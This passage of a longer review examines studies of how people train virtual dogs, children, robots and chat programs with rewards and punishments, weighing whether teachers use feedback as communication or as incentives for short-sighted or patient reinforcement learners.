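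In their discussion, they go further and say that people gave *more* rewards to reward-maximizing learners in Experiments 3a and 3b. Their regression tables don't really support this. In Experiment 3a, the reliable difference was among the reward maximizers, where model-based dogs received slightly more than model-free ones (an estimate of 0.05). Experiment 3b showed no reliable overall difference either. People gave reward maximizers slightly more for steps closer to the house, and the estimates imply slightly less for the first step. Averaged over the three steps, the difference is under 0.01. So people did not cut rewards more for the dogs that exploited them, but they weren't noticeably more generous to those dogs as a group.

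People lowered their rewards over time, whichever learner they trained. The table shows the reward the regressions imply for the first correct step.

| Experiment | Start of training | Change per day | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a: dog, random steps | 0.63 | −0.009 | 0.54 |
| 3b: dog, no random steps | 0.61 | −0.027 | 0.34 |
| 3c: child, random steps | 0.71 | −0.010 | 0.61 |

Rewards fell about three times as fast in Experiment 3b, where the dog's behavior was easiest to interpret. Ho and colleagues found no reliable difference in the decline between learners, and take this as evidence that people weren't responding to dogs that exploited them.

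But the action-signaling dogs are an imperfect baseline. They soon mastered the task, and Experiment 2 and MacGlashan's study suggest that people tend to praise a correct step less once they expect it. The reward-maximizing dogs kept failing, so their teachers should have kept praising correct steps. If both groups of teachers cut their rewards at a similar rate, some teachers of reward maximizers may have done so for a different reason, such as noticing that their dog was circling for praise. The tendency to praise expected steps less could also explain why the model-based dogs in Experiment 3a received slightly more reward. They were doing worse, so their correct steps may have looked more like progress.

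Ho's thesis has direct evidence that some people did adapt. In the earlier version of Experiment 3b, he took the participants whose dog completed the task in four steps on at least one day and aligned their feedback to the first such day. Those with reward-maximizing dogs had lowered their rewards for all the intermediate actions, and the loops had largely disappeared from their feedback. Several wrote afterward that they had changed the size of the rewards because they realized the dog was trying to get more rewards out of them. Ho concluded that teachers recognize a reward maximizer and switch strategies when its behavior is regular enough for them to interpret.

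The paper published four years later, in 2019, says the same kind of adaptation "does not occur", even without random steps. The two conclusions come from different analyses, and the two versions of the experiment also gave the optimistic learners different starting values. The 2019 analysis averages over everyone who trained a given kind of learner, so it could miss a minority who adapted. The thesis looks only at people who succeeded. Because lower rewards remove the loops, this selects people who lowered their rewards for any reason, including boredom.

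The written comments are harder to explain away, although Ho doesn't say how many people made them. The number of people who succeeded also suggests that people weren't helpless. In the thesis, 21 of the 30 people with a neutral model-based dog had at least one perfect day, compared with all 31 of those with a uniform-prior action-signaling dog. One perfect day is an easy standard to meet, and neutral dogs can do the task even if their teacher's feedback doesn't change. Still, it seems safer to say that most people did not adapt enough within ten days than that people do not adapt.

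Ho also found that people who would rather have a 15% chance of a million dollars than a certain $500 were more likely to succeed with the reward-maximizing dogs. He suggests that switching strategies takes deliberate thought. The finding comes from one of many comparisons of individual differences, so it is weak evidence at most.

### A four-year-old instead of a dog

In Experiment 3c, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex, who liked to play in the mud and then walk through the house. Participants had to teach him to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet. The grid was the same, except that wood replaced the path and carpet replaced the garden. The buttons now offered harsh scolding, mild scolding, doing nothing, mild praise and high praise.

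On the whole, people do not seem to have treated a child differently from a dog, since their rewards again failed to remove the loops and the reward-maximizing version of Alex again did worse. They might have expected a four-year-old to understand what "well done" means, and so used feedback as a message for Alex and as an incentive only for dogs. They might also have expected a child to be cleverer at getting what he wants, and so guarded more carefully against loops.

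The experiment changed both the learner and the feedback, because participants couldn't give Alex a biscuit or a shock. We therefore can't attribute small differences from Experiment 3a, such as the slightly higher rewards, to his being a child. This probably doesn't seriously affect the main result, since Experiment 1b found no difference between physical and verbal feedback for dogs.

The larger limit is that no child took part, so the experiment shows only how people treat a cartoon figure they have been told is a child. Ho and colleagues note that participants knew the dogs and children were virtual, and they leave open whether real parents create loops that their children exploit. They argue that because children and dogs are good at maximizing rewards, feedback full of loops would mean either that people are hopeless at teaching with rewards or that children and dogs interpret the feedback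 as communication. They think the second is likely, and cite evidence that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signs of communicative intent such as eye contact.

A real dog gets full and a real child gets bored, so a loop of rewarded actions that is worth repeating forever on a grid may soon stop being worth repeating for them. Parents also have years to notice that their child is exploiting the rewards, and they can explain in words what they want.

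### What a teacher can see in ten days

Participants had little chance to recognize a reward maximizer. A dog that heads straight up the path reaches the tile beside the house in three steps, leaving seven in the day, enough for only one four-step loop through the garden. Over ten days, a teacher might see about ten complete loops, or fewer if the dog takes a few days to find them. In Experiments 3a and 3c, one step in five was random, so a dog circling for praise could look confused or easily distracted.

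Pacing back and forth on the path would be easier to spot, because a dog can do it three times in seven steps. But even a teacher who notices the pacing may not realize that the dog walks back down the path because she said "Good dog!" for correct steps on the way up.

Ho and colleagues interpret the persistence as people continuing to communicate even when communication isn't working. But a teacher who thinks only in terms of incentives would also keep praising correct steps if she hadn't noticed the loop. She might even give more praise near the house, hoping to draw the dog inside. People in Experiment 3b gave reward-maximizing dogs slightly larger rewards for later steps, which fits this teacher at least as well as one who is communicating.

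Experiment 3b is the best evidence that teachers weren't simply failing to notice the loop, because its dogs took no random steps and the average teacher still didn't cut rewards more for the dogs that exploited them. But written comments from the earlier version suggest that noticing made the difference for some people, who changed their feedback once they understood the dog. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask teachers during training what they think the learner is trying to do, then compare feedback from those who have and haven't noticed the loop.

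More information about the learner may not be enough by itself. Chuang and colleagues showed some teachers in their dog-training task how each possible response would change the dog's internal state in real time, but this helped only weakly. Their task was different, and the dog's changing estimates may not have meant much to people who had never heard of Q-learning.

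## Whether teachers communicate or merely expect a short-sighted learner

Fido's owner might think that dogs want biscuits but consider only the next one. She would reward every correct step, because a biscuit waiting in the house can't influence a dog still three steps away. She wouldn't worry about loops either, because such a dog won't accept a scolding now to get praise later. Her feedback would look the same as that of an owner who uses biscuits to signal the right direction, but she would mean them only as incentives.

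Ho and colleagues pointed out in 2015 that such a dog behaves just like the action-signaling learner in their simpler model. With γ at 0, a step's value is only the feedback for that step, so the dog, like that learner, takes whichever action earns the most on its current tile.

Positive reward cycles are therefore evidence that people don't have a *patient* reward maximizer in mind. They can't show whether people are communicating or giving incentives to a myopic learner. Teachers could plausibly expect myopia, since Thorndike thought that delayed feedback did very little.

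Myopia doesn't explain all the feedback in Experiment 1a, though. State training makes walking away from the house as good as walking toward it, so it provides poor incentives for a myopic learner as well as poor signals.

### What a dog likes and what it plans for

Ho and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that teachers expected a short-sighted learner with their questions about dogs' preferences. Nine out of ten participants said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. The researchers took this to mean that people believe dogs value future rewards enough to be tempted by the loop. If praise and scolding count equally and come one step apart, the sequence has a positive value only when γ is above about 0.79, so on this interpretation these participants thought of dogs as fairly patient.

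But the question was only whether the dog would like the sequence. An owner may be sure that her dog would prefer a bath followed by a long walk to an afternoon on the sofa, and still not expect him to climb into the tub to get the walk. To exploit the loop, Fido has to foresee that stepping into the garden leads to praise a few steps later, and act on that.

Participants may not have thought about delay. Most of them also thought that a dog would like two scoldings followed by two praises. If praise and scolding carry equal weight, that sequence has a negative value at every γ below 1, because the scoldings come first. Participants may have thought that praise matters more to a dog than scolding does, or that a dog judges an experience by how it ends. In either case, it is hard to infer a discount rate from their answers.

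A teacher can also expect a dog to miss the loop without thinking the dog is indifferent to the future. An owner who pictures a dog like the neutral model-free ones in Experiment 3 might say that the dog would enjoy the loop but never find it.

So the preference questions rule out one defense of the reinforcement hypothesis, that people thought the scoldings in the loop would outweigh the praise, but they leave open the possibility that people expected a short-sighted learner. It would have been more useful to put the dog on tile D, show participants the feedback it had received so far, and ask where it would go next.

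### Dogs with different amounts of patience

Ho and colleagues never had people train a myopic learner, but Chuang and colleagues did, in the version of their dog-training study published in 2021. That version compared an action-signaling dog with reward-maximizing dogs that had four different discount rates. Mark Ho and Joseph Austerweil worked on both this study and the path-following experiments.

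The dog moved along a corridor of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. It started beside the door and returned there whenever it went inside. Training succeeded as soon as the dog preferred the right-hand step on all four tiles at once, and failed if this had not happened within 40 steps.

The teacher therefore had to drive the dog away from the door before she could teach it to come back. Chuang and colleagues compare this to teaching a child to forage for berries, which means getting her to leave a good bush.

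In this version, teachers could see the dog's current preference on each tile and how that preference would change as they moved the feedback slider. One in ten of the dog's steps was random, and a squirrel appeared on the screen to explain the move.

Chuang and colleagues report recruiting 330 people and excluding 15, which would leave 315, but they give the final number as 305. Each person trained three dogs of one type, and the session counts in the table add up to 915, which matches 305 people. The reported percentages also fit those counts, so 305 is probably right and either the number recruited or the number excluded is wrong.

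| Learner | Sessions (inferred) | Successful | Steps when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0 | 171 | 56.1% | 18.3 |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.1 | 171 | 51.5% | 18.9 |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.45 | 171 | 42.1% | 18.5 |
| Reward-maximizing, γ = 0.9 | 204 | 28.4% | 17.2 |
| Action-signaling | 198 | 35.4% | 17.6 |

Success rates fell steadily as the dogs became more patient, but only three of the ten pairwise differences were statistically significant. People did better with the fully myopic dog than with the action-signaling dog (p = 0.010) and the dog with γ = 0.9 (p < 0.001). They also did better with γ = 0.1 than with γ = 0.9 (p < 0.005). Success rates for the action-signaling dog did not differ reliably from those for the dogs with γ of 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9, and successful training took about the same time for all five dogs.

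Chuang and colleagues conclude that teachers expect learners to be myopic, and that their results are inconsistent with those of Ho and colleagues. But the two studies mostly made different comparisons. Ho and colleagues compared action-signaling learners with reward maximizers that valued future rewards enough to exploit loops. The closest comparison in the corridor experiment is between the action-signaling dog and the dog with γ = 0.9. The action-signaling dog did better by seven percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The corridor experiment also compared the action-signaling dog with a myopic dog, and the myopic dog did better.

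The patient dog struggles at least partly because of a familiar problem: it can earn more by retracing its steps than by finishing. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for every step toward the door and nothing for a step away. A dog beside the door can go in for 1, or step back first and then walk in. With γ = 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the dog steps back. With γ = 0.45, it is worth only 0.65, so the dog goes in. The test was lenient about this problem because a dog passed as soon as it preferred the right actions, even if the same feedback would later have made it pace up and down the corridor.

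### Whether an easy learner is an expected learner

To use teachers' performance to infer what they expect, Chuang and colleagues need to show that some dogs aren't just easier to teach than others. They prove that if two learners in their family start with the same ranking of the actions on each tile, a perfect teacher needs the same number of steps on average to teach either one. This holds regardless of the discount rate, the learning rate, and whether the learner maximizes reward or uses action signaling.

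The proof relies on the fact that, after any step, the right amount of reward or punishment can move the action just taken to any place in the learner's ranking for that tile without reordering the other actions. So for any feedback the teacher gives one learner, some amount of feedback would give the other the same ranking. The two then behave alike, and the teacher can repeat this at every step.

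Chuang and colleagues trained a computer program to teach the dog in the corridor. The program succeeded in all 1,000 simulated lessons, taking 11 steps on average, while people took 17 to 19 even when they succeeded. The program first drew the dog to the far end with as little feedback as possible, then taught it to go right on each tile.

The theorem applies to perfect teachers, and people in the corridor were far from perfect. Two learners can be equally easy for a perfect teacher but differ a lot in how much harm a mistake does. The theorem also assumes that the teacher can give feedback of any size, but the slider limited it.

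This matters most for the action-signaling dog. Its learning rule amounts to the Bayesian rule from the path-following experiments. All policies are equally likely at the start, and a constant, κ, replaces the slope k. Chuang and colleagues used κ = 1 instead of 2, but they proved that κ doesn't affect which action this dog prefers. So people struggled in the corridor with essentially the same learner that others had found easy to train in the path-following task.

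The difference is that teachers in the corridor have to reverse lessons they have already taught. Suppose a teacher has given the dog +1 three times for going left from a tile. The action-signaling dog is then about 95% sure that left is correct. Three punishments of −1 only bring it back to 50%, and it needs slightly more punishment before it switches to going right. With the study's learning rate of 0.9, a myopic dog values going left at 0.999 after the same three rewards. One punishment lowers this to about −0.80, so it goes right the next time.

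Chuang and colleagues give much the same explanation, that an action-signaling dog's strong beliefs are hard to change. But this reflects a difference in memory, since the action-signaling dog weighs all past feedback for a step equally, while the myopic dog relies mostly on the latest. A signaling learner that expected its teacher to change her mind would also give more weight to recent feedback and would behave much like the myopic dog. The study therefore doesn't show that people would rather motivate a dog than inform it.

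The corridor also forces the teacher to mislead the action-signaling dog, which takes feedback as evidence about the target policy. She wants the dog to go inside from the tile beside the door, yet she has to punish it for doing so. A teacher who honestly marked correct steps as correct would leave the dog moving back and forth between the first tile and the house, and only about one step in twenty would take it the other way by accident. It's not surprising that a learner designed to believe its teacher does badly here.

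Chuang and colleagues caution that their task and participants differed from those of Ho and colleagues, and suggest that people may simply be better at teaching a predictable student. This seems plausible because the task displayed the dog's preferences. A teacher of the myopic dog saw the full effect of a reward as soon as she moved the slider, whereas a teacher of the patient dog saw the effect on one tile and had to work out how it would later spread to the others.

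The same objection applies to Experiment 3, where Ho and colleagues also infer what teachers expect partly from which learners the teachers train well. People may have found the action-signaling dogs easy to train because those dogs can learn even from sloppy incentives. The corridor study is useful mainly because it tests an alternative that the path-following experiments left out, though it doesn't show that the alternative is true.

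### Machines that look only one step ahead

Engineers had found advantages in short-sighted learners earlier. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) describe TAMER, the algorithm that unlearned a behavior in the comparison with COACH, as a reward maximizer with γ = 0. They point out that at γ = 0, learning the value of actions reduces to learning to predict the teacher's feedback. TAMER can therefore be described equally well as maximizing immediate reward or as learning what its teacher approves of, and its behavior would not show which description is right.

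Other designers had also discounted future rewards heavily, without explaining why. When programmers write the rewards themselves, they rarely set γ below 0.9. Knox and Stone found that systems learning from human feedback had used 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone had already traced the need for short-sighted learners to teachers' habit of giving more reward than punishment. They call the resulting loops "positive circuits". In earlier studies of Tetris and a driving task, 45 of 46 teachers gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris teachers gave mostly rewards even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines in a game. Ratings in Experiment 1a averaged about zero,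 but its participants had to rate every possible step, including all the wrong ones.

In the driving task, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Knox and Stone took the feedback of 19 people who had taught this task to TAMER, turned each person's feedback into a fixed set of rewards, and had new learners maximize those rewards at various discount rates (γ). At γ = 1, all 19 sets of rewards produced the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 of them did. For every teacher, the car at γ = 1 never reached the top but collected more predicted reward than at γ = 0. However, these teachers had been working with a short-sighted learner and might have given different feedback to a far-sighted one.

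Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study in which people directly taught learners with different discount rates. The learner was a simulated robot looking for water in a maze of 30 tiles, and people rated how well it was doing by pressing two keys, worth +1 and −1. The shortest route took 19 steps. A session ended after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps. After exclusions, 42 teachers remained, with 7 to 10 at each of five discount rates.

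Robots with γ = 0 reached the water all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but did not differ reliably from those with γ = 0.7. Thirty-five of the 42 teachers gave feedback containing at least one loop that would trap a learner with γ = 1. Half of the teachers who punished more than they rewarded still created such a loop.

This study also found some evidence that teachers adapt. All the teachers of myopic robots gave more reward than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment. This may be partly because the patient robots made more mistakes. But if teachers were only reacting to mistakes, the robots that never reached the water should have received the lowest ratios of reward to punishment, and at each discount rate they received the highest. One teacher of a robot with γ = 0.9 wrote that the reward key got little response and that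 only the punishment key worked. Knox and Stone suggest that patient robots led teachers to punish more, and that these robots also failed when teachers stayed generous with reward.

A teacher has to teach a myopic learner every step. Such a learner can learn a route from feedback, but it can't learn that the water is the goal and then work out another route to it.

### When reaching the goal is not the end

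Knox and Stone found a way to keep the learner far-sighted while avoiding most of the loops. They ran the maze again, but this time reaching the water sent the robot back to the start without ending the task, so the rewards it expected from its next trip could also affect its choices. They call this a continuing task, as opposed to an episodic one, which ends at the goal.

In the earlier example of Fido's yard, the four-step garden loop earns a total of +1, so Fido has reason to repeat it if going inside ends his rewards. But if going inside returns him to the start of the path, he can repeat the walk home too, and it earns 2.5 in the same number of steps. A patient Fido will then go home as often as he can.

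With 20 to 23 teachers at each discount rate, success no longer depended reliably on γ when γ was below 1, and the robots with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of complete success. Knox and Stone then tested the successful robots in situations they hadn't been taught to handle. Of the 19 with γ = 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten tiles off the best route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with one robot at γ = 0.9, one at γ = 1 and none at the lower discount rates. Robots with different discount rates may have explored different parts of the maze during training, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of γ, but the difference is large.

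The remedy also depended on how the robot planned. The successful robots recalculated the value of every tile about 40 times per step, which would not be possible in a larger task. When Knox and Stone gave the robot a method that concentrated on nearby tiles, it took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, instead of 93. They suspect that generous teachers make familiar tiles look better to the robot than unvisited ones, so it stays near the tiles it knows.

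These results suggest another reason an owner might reward every step as an incentive and foresee no trouble. Even if she doesn't think Fido is short-sighted, she might assume that he will get another walk and more biscuits after he enters the house. The reward maximizers in the path-following experiments treat the house as the end of all reward, which would be an odd assumption about a real dog. This explanation is incomplete, though, because if Fido gets one walk a day however he behaves, going inside early doesn't bring tomorrow's biscuits any closer, and he still gains by circling first.

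### From "not reinforcement" to "communication"

The title of the 2019 paper makes two claims, that people teach with rewards as communication and that they don't teach with them as reinforcements. The evidence against reinforcement counts against the idea that teachers have a patient learner in mind and think that reward stops at the goal. Evidence against that one idea isn't enough to show that teachers communicate, because some may have no theory of the learner at all and may praise what they like and scold what they don't.

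Ho and colleagues cite some research that favors communication over short-sighted incentives. In experiments by Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, people who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender showed that he understood the punishment as a message. Someone who only wanted to make the behavior unpleasant would have no reason to care whether the offender understood. But the people punishing in these experiments were victims taking revenge, and a teacher training a dog may want something different.

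Their own experiments provide a hint in each direction. In Experiment 2b, people kept rewarding correct steps after a dog had been perfect for a week. This looks more like an incentive, which has to continue, than a message, which doesn't need repeating once the learner has understood it. But people had also cut the reward roughly in half by then, and they would have no reason to do that if they thought the dog cared only about its next reward.

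Ho and colleagues concede that their two strategies aren't the only ones possible and that people may often mix them. They also leave it to future work to explain how the use of rewards as signals grows out of rewards being pleasant. This link makes the strategies harder to separate, because even an owner who gives biscuits purely as messages has to assume that her dog likes them. We can still ask whether she would change her feedback if she learned something new about how the dog thinks.

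An experiment could separate these two explanations by independently varying what teachers are told about the dog's foresight and its understanding. Researchers would tell some teachers that their dog plans its whole walk in advance, and others that it thinks only about the next step. Within each group, they would tell half that the dog tries to work out what its owner wants, and half that it cares only about biscuits. Before starting, everyone would watch a few examples and predict where the dog would go next, so the researchers could check who had understood the description. The yard and the feedback options would be the same for everyone.

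If people reward every step because they expect the dog to be short-sighted, they should cut the rewards for intermediate actions when they hear that it plans ahead. They should do so even for a dog that tries to understand them, since it likes biscuits too. If people are communicating, foresight should make little difference to how they treat a dog that wants to understand. It should matter mainly for a dog that cares only about biscuits, because such a dog will walk in circles to get them if it plans ahead.

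Limiting the teacher's supply of biscuits would provide a second test. When a correct step gets no response, the action-signaling learner's beliefs don't change, but a myopic learner with a learning rate of 0.9 lowers its estimate from 0.5 to 0.05. A teacher who thinks she is informing the dog can therefore use all her biscuits on steps it hasn't learned yet, while one who thinks she is rewarding a short-sighted dog has to save some for the steps it already knows.

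## Results from other tasks, interfaces and learners

Every experiment in the 2019 paper used online workers as teachers and the same nine-tile map, which has one short path with obvious wrong turns. The interface prompted the teachers to respond to every step. People might give different feedback in a bigger task, or to a learner that doesn't wait for them to respond. Other researchers have watched people reward and punish a chat program, a simulated cook and a dog that chases rats. Few of them set out to compare signals with incentives, so we have to infer what their results imply about that comparison.

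### Hugs for a chat program

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes Cobot, a program that ran in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted by text in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up sports, introducing two users, or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which everyone who agrees with a remark joins in. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Some ordinary gestures also counted as feedback, with a hug treated as a small reward and a spank as a small punishment.

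Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received feedback 3,171 times from 254 users, so roughly 19 out of 20 actions drew no response. Most users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more.

Cobot learned what its most dedicated teachers liked, even though its average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean that a reinforcement learning program was getting worse. One of these teachers, whom Isbell and colleagues call User M, gave feedback 594 times and strongly preferred roll calls. Cobot learned to choose roll calls for User M with a probability of 0.99, but User M gave feedback less often as the experiment went on.

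This looks more like signaling than reinforcement. Users who had made a preference clear could stop giving rewards, whereas users who thought Cobot started roll calls to get rewards would have had a reason to continue. But nobody had to train Cobot, and users may have become bored. Isbell and colleagues also point out that tastes change, and that LambdaMOO users valued novelty so highly that a popular feature could become irritating.

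Some of the feedback may not have been teaching. Many users had been hugging and spanking Cobot long before it could learn from them, presumably to show what they thought of its replies. They may have had no theory of the learner and just praised what they liked. The path-following experiments also leave this possibility open.

### Rewards for what comes next

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, compared with nine in Fido's yard.

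People dragged the mouse to send the robot a reward between −1 and +1, which they could do at any time while it worked. If they clicked on an object, the reward was about that object. The robot's learning algorithm treated all rewards alike, whether or not they were about an object, but the clicks let the researchers see what people meant to comment on.

In reinforcement learning, a reward applies to something the learner has already done. But 8 of the 18 people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had last used. When the robot is facing the shelf and the bowl there is still empty, a reward for the bowl can only be about the future, because the robot has done nothing with the bowl that deserves praise. Fifteen people rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray in this situation. In interviews, many said they had used object rewards to show the robot what to pick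 up next.

A reward-maximizing learner misinterprets this. If the robot has just turned toward the shelf, the learner credits the reward to the turn and learns nothing about the bowl. The action-signaling learner in the path-following experiments would make the same mistake, because it also assumes that feedback is about the last step. So these teachers were communicating in a way that neither of Ho's models covers.

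Rewarding an action before it happens is better evidence against short-sighted incentives than the loops are, because a teacher who expects a learner to care only about its next reward has no reason to reward it early. She might be luring the learner, as an owner shakes a biscuit tin to bring her dog indoors, but then the early reward is a promise, and she should give the learner what she promised after it acts. The instructions also encouraged people to use rewards to communicate, since they called the rewards "messages" and explained that clicking on an object tells Sophie what the message is about.

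On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were positive. Most participants gave more reward than punishment even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was mostly getting things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage the robot, and that they may have stopped punishing it because it didn't visibly react to punishment.

All but one of the participants taught the robot the task, even though the robot was a reward maximizer. This is some evidence against the view that people can't train such learners. However, the robot may have been easier to train because its discount rate was only 0.75, which meant it looked about four steps ahead, and because participants could continue for as long as they wanted. The study also had no action-signaling learner for comparison, and such a learner might have been easier to teach.

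People also kept giving rewards, averaging 0.77 per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, as it did with Cobot's users. They think that people gave more feedback once they realized it was working, and some participants said so. Another possible reason is that people stopped training when they were satisfied, whereas the teachers in Experiment 2b had to keep watching through a week of perfect walks.

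People did adapt to the robot in one respect. Many tried object rewards early on, noticed that they made no special difference, and stopped using them. This supports the idea that teachers change their feedback when they can see its effect, which was hard to see when the dog was walking in circles.

### What silence means

A teacher who says nothing may mean that the learner should carry on or that it isn't doing what she wants. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, found that people differ in how they use silence, and built a learner that takes these differences into account.

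Participants trained a cartoon dog to guard a cornfield. Every two seconds, a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The teacher could press one key to reward the dog, press another to punish it, or do nothing. Across two studies, 169 people took part, some of them university students and others amateur dog trainers recruited through online forums.

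Loftin and colleagues sorted the teaching by whether people responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the incorrect ones. In 125 cases, more than half the total, teachers usually rewarded correct moves and ignored mistakes, so silence was a sign that the dog had done something wrong. In 93 cases they usually responded to both, in 6 they usually punished mistakes and ignored correct moves, and in 3 they rarely responded to either. These counts add up to 227, so they probably refer to training sessions rather than people.

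The learner is called SABL, for Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning. It assumes that a teacher misjudges a move with a small probability ε. If she thinks the move was correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is therefore

P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

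P(silence | incorrect) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose the dog has no idea where to go, so each of the four directions has a 25% chance of being right. It runs up, and the teacher does nothing. The table uses ε = 0.05 and the values of μ that Loftin and colleagues gave their simulated teachers.

| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence if correct | Silence if incorrect | Chance that "up" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
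| Responds to everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |

Depending on the teacher's habit, the same silence can make the dog almost certain that it was wrong or fairly confident that it was right. An explicit reward is 19 times as likely after a correct move as after an incorrect one whatever the habit, so it raises the dog's initial 25% confidence that it was right to about 86%.

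SABL must be given the teacher's habit in advance, while an extended version, I-SABL, infers it during training. Once rewards have established the right direction for one rat position, I-SABL can use the teacher's earlier responses to right and wrong moves there to interpret her silence at other positions.

With human teachers, SABL learned all 12 responses in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as numbers did so in 17% and 19%. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted it as a reward of zero. In the second study, which included only dog trainers, I-SABL learned everything in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL's success rate was less than half its rate in the first study, so results from different groups of teachers are hard to compare.

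These results show that a learner can do better by treating feedback as information, but they are little help in working out what the teachers had in mind. Each rat requires a single move, and the next rat appears whatever the dog does, so, as with the two levers, the feedback can't be used to tell which kind of learner a teacher has in mind. When a teacher pressed keys repeatedly in response to a move, SABL used only the last response, while the numerical learners added all the responses together. This may also account for part of SABL's advantage.

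Loftin and colleagues also tested a task with many steps, but only with simulated teachers. The learner had to identify which of 48 places in a 15-by-15 grid was the goal and which of two kinds of obstacle to avoid. I-SABL did well with all three of the teachers' habits in the table. With a teacher that mostly punished, it needed about 76 steps to identify the task but only about 15 explicit responses, because it interpreted silence as approval. SABL failed in most runs when it assumed that such a teacher mostly rewarded.

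In the path-following experiments, feedback without loops wouldn't have shown that people were managing incentives. A teacher who scolds Fido's mistakes and otherwise says nothing until he reaches the house avoids loops, so her feedback looks like a well-designed set of incentives. But she may only be telling him when he goes wrong.

### Teachers who mostly say nothing

Most teachers in a later study by the same group gave very little feedback, even in a task with many steps. *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (Peng, Loftin and colleagues, 2015) analyzed how 30 Mechanical Turk workers trained a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog walked through colored rooms and pushed objects by walking into them. It considered a limited set of tasks the command might mean, planned a route for the most likely one, and revised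 its guess after feedback. It learned to carry out the command in 90% of cases.

In about four-fifths of the training sessions, people neither rewarded most correct steps nor punished most incorrect ones. In about an eighth, they punished most incorrect steps but gave no feedback on most correct ones. They rewarded most correct steps in only about 5% of sessions.

This is nearly the opposite of the path-following experiments, where people kept rewarding intermediate actions for days. Peng and colleagues explain that the dog often behaved correctly without feedback, so people had little reason to comment. It also kept walking whether or not they responded. In the path-following task, the interface prompted people to judge each step separately, which may partly explain their generous rewards and the loops those rewards produced.

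Teachers also grew quieter over time. Twenty people trained the dog on the same command more than once, across 54 tasks. In 70% of these tasks, they gave less explicit feedback as they went on. In 90% of the cases where someone switched from punishing mistakes to saying almost nothing, the dog had already carried out the command successfully. Peng and colleagues suggest that people had stopped training the dog and started testing it. If so, silence didn't mean anything about the particular step, because the teacher was waiting to see what the dog would do on its own.

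It is hard to say whether this favors signals or incentives. People who think of feedback as a message can save it for when the learner misunderstands, and the tutorial encouraged this by telling participants that punishment could signal to the dog to consider a different task. But people who want to deter mistakes would also give no feedback to a dog that was behaving well. The study does show that people don't always reward every correct step, so we shouldn't expect them to create as many loops in every task as they did in Fido's yard.

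When the dog took small, fast steps, people succeeded in 78% of tasks, compared with 91% to 93% in the other conditions, though this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Peng and colleagues noticed that a teacher might punish a fast dog twice for the same mistake. The dog changed its plan after the first punishment and then applied the second to the new plan.

### Feedback as a label, with a simulated teacher

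Around the same time, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, proposed that machines should treat feedback as a label on an action, meaning "right" or "wrong", and not convert it into reward. (MacGlashan and colleagues later used the name "policy shaping" for a way of teaching, but here it refers to a way of learning.)

Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability C. If an action in some state has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, then before the learner considers the other actions, the probability that it is the best action is

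C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, this is about 94%. The action-signaling learner in the path-following experiments uses a very similar rule. A "Good dog!" there counts for as much as a "right" label does here when C is about 0.73.

Advise also learns from the task's own rewards, such as points in a video game. It calculates the probability that each action is best, once from its own experience and once from the teacher's labels, and multiplies the two. The teacher therefore has most influence where the learner's experience doesn't clearly favor one action.

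Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labeled every action correctly, Advise improved on learning without a teacher by 77% of the maximum possible score in Pac-Man and 45% in Frogger. Converting the labels to rewards gave improvements of 54% and 11%. When the teacher labeled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise was still the best method in Frogger, but in Pac-Man two methods that turned labels into numbers did better.

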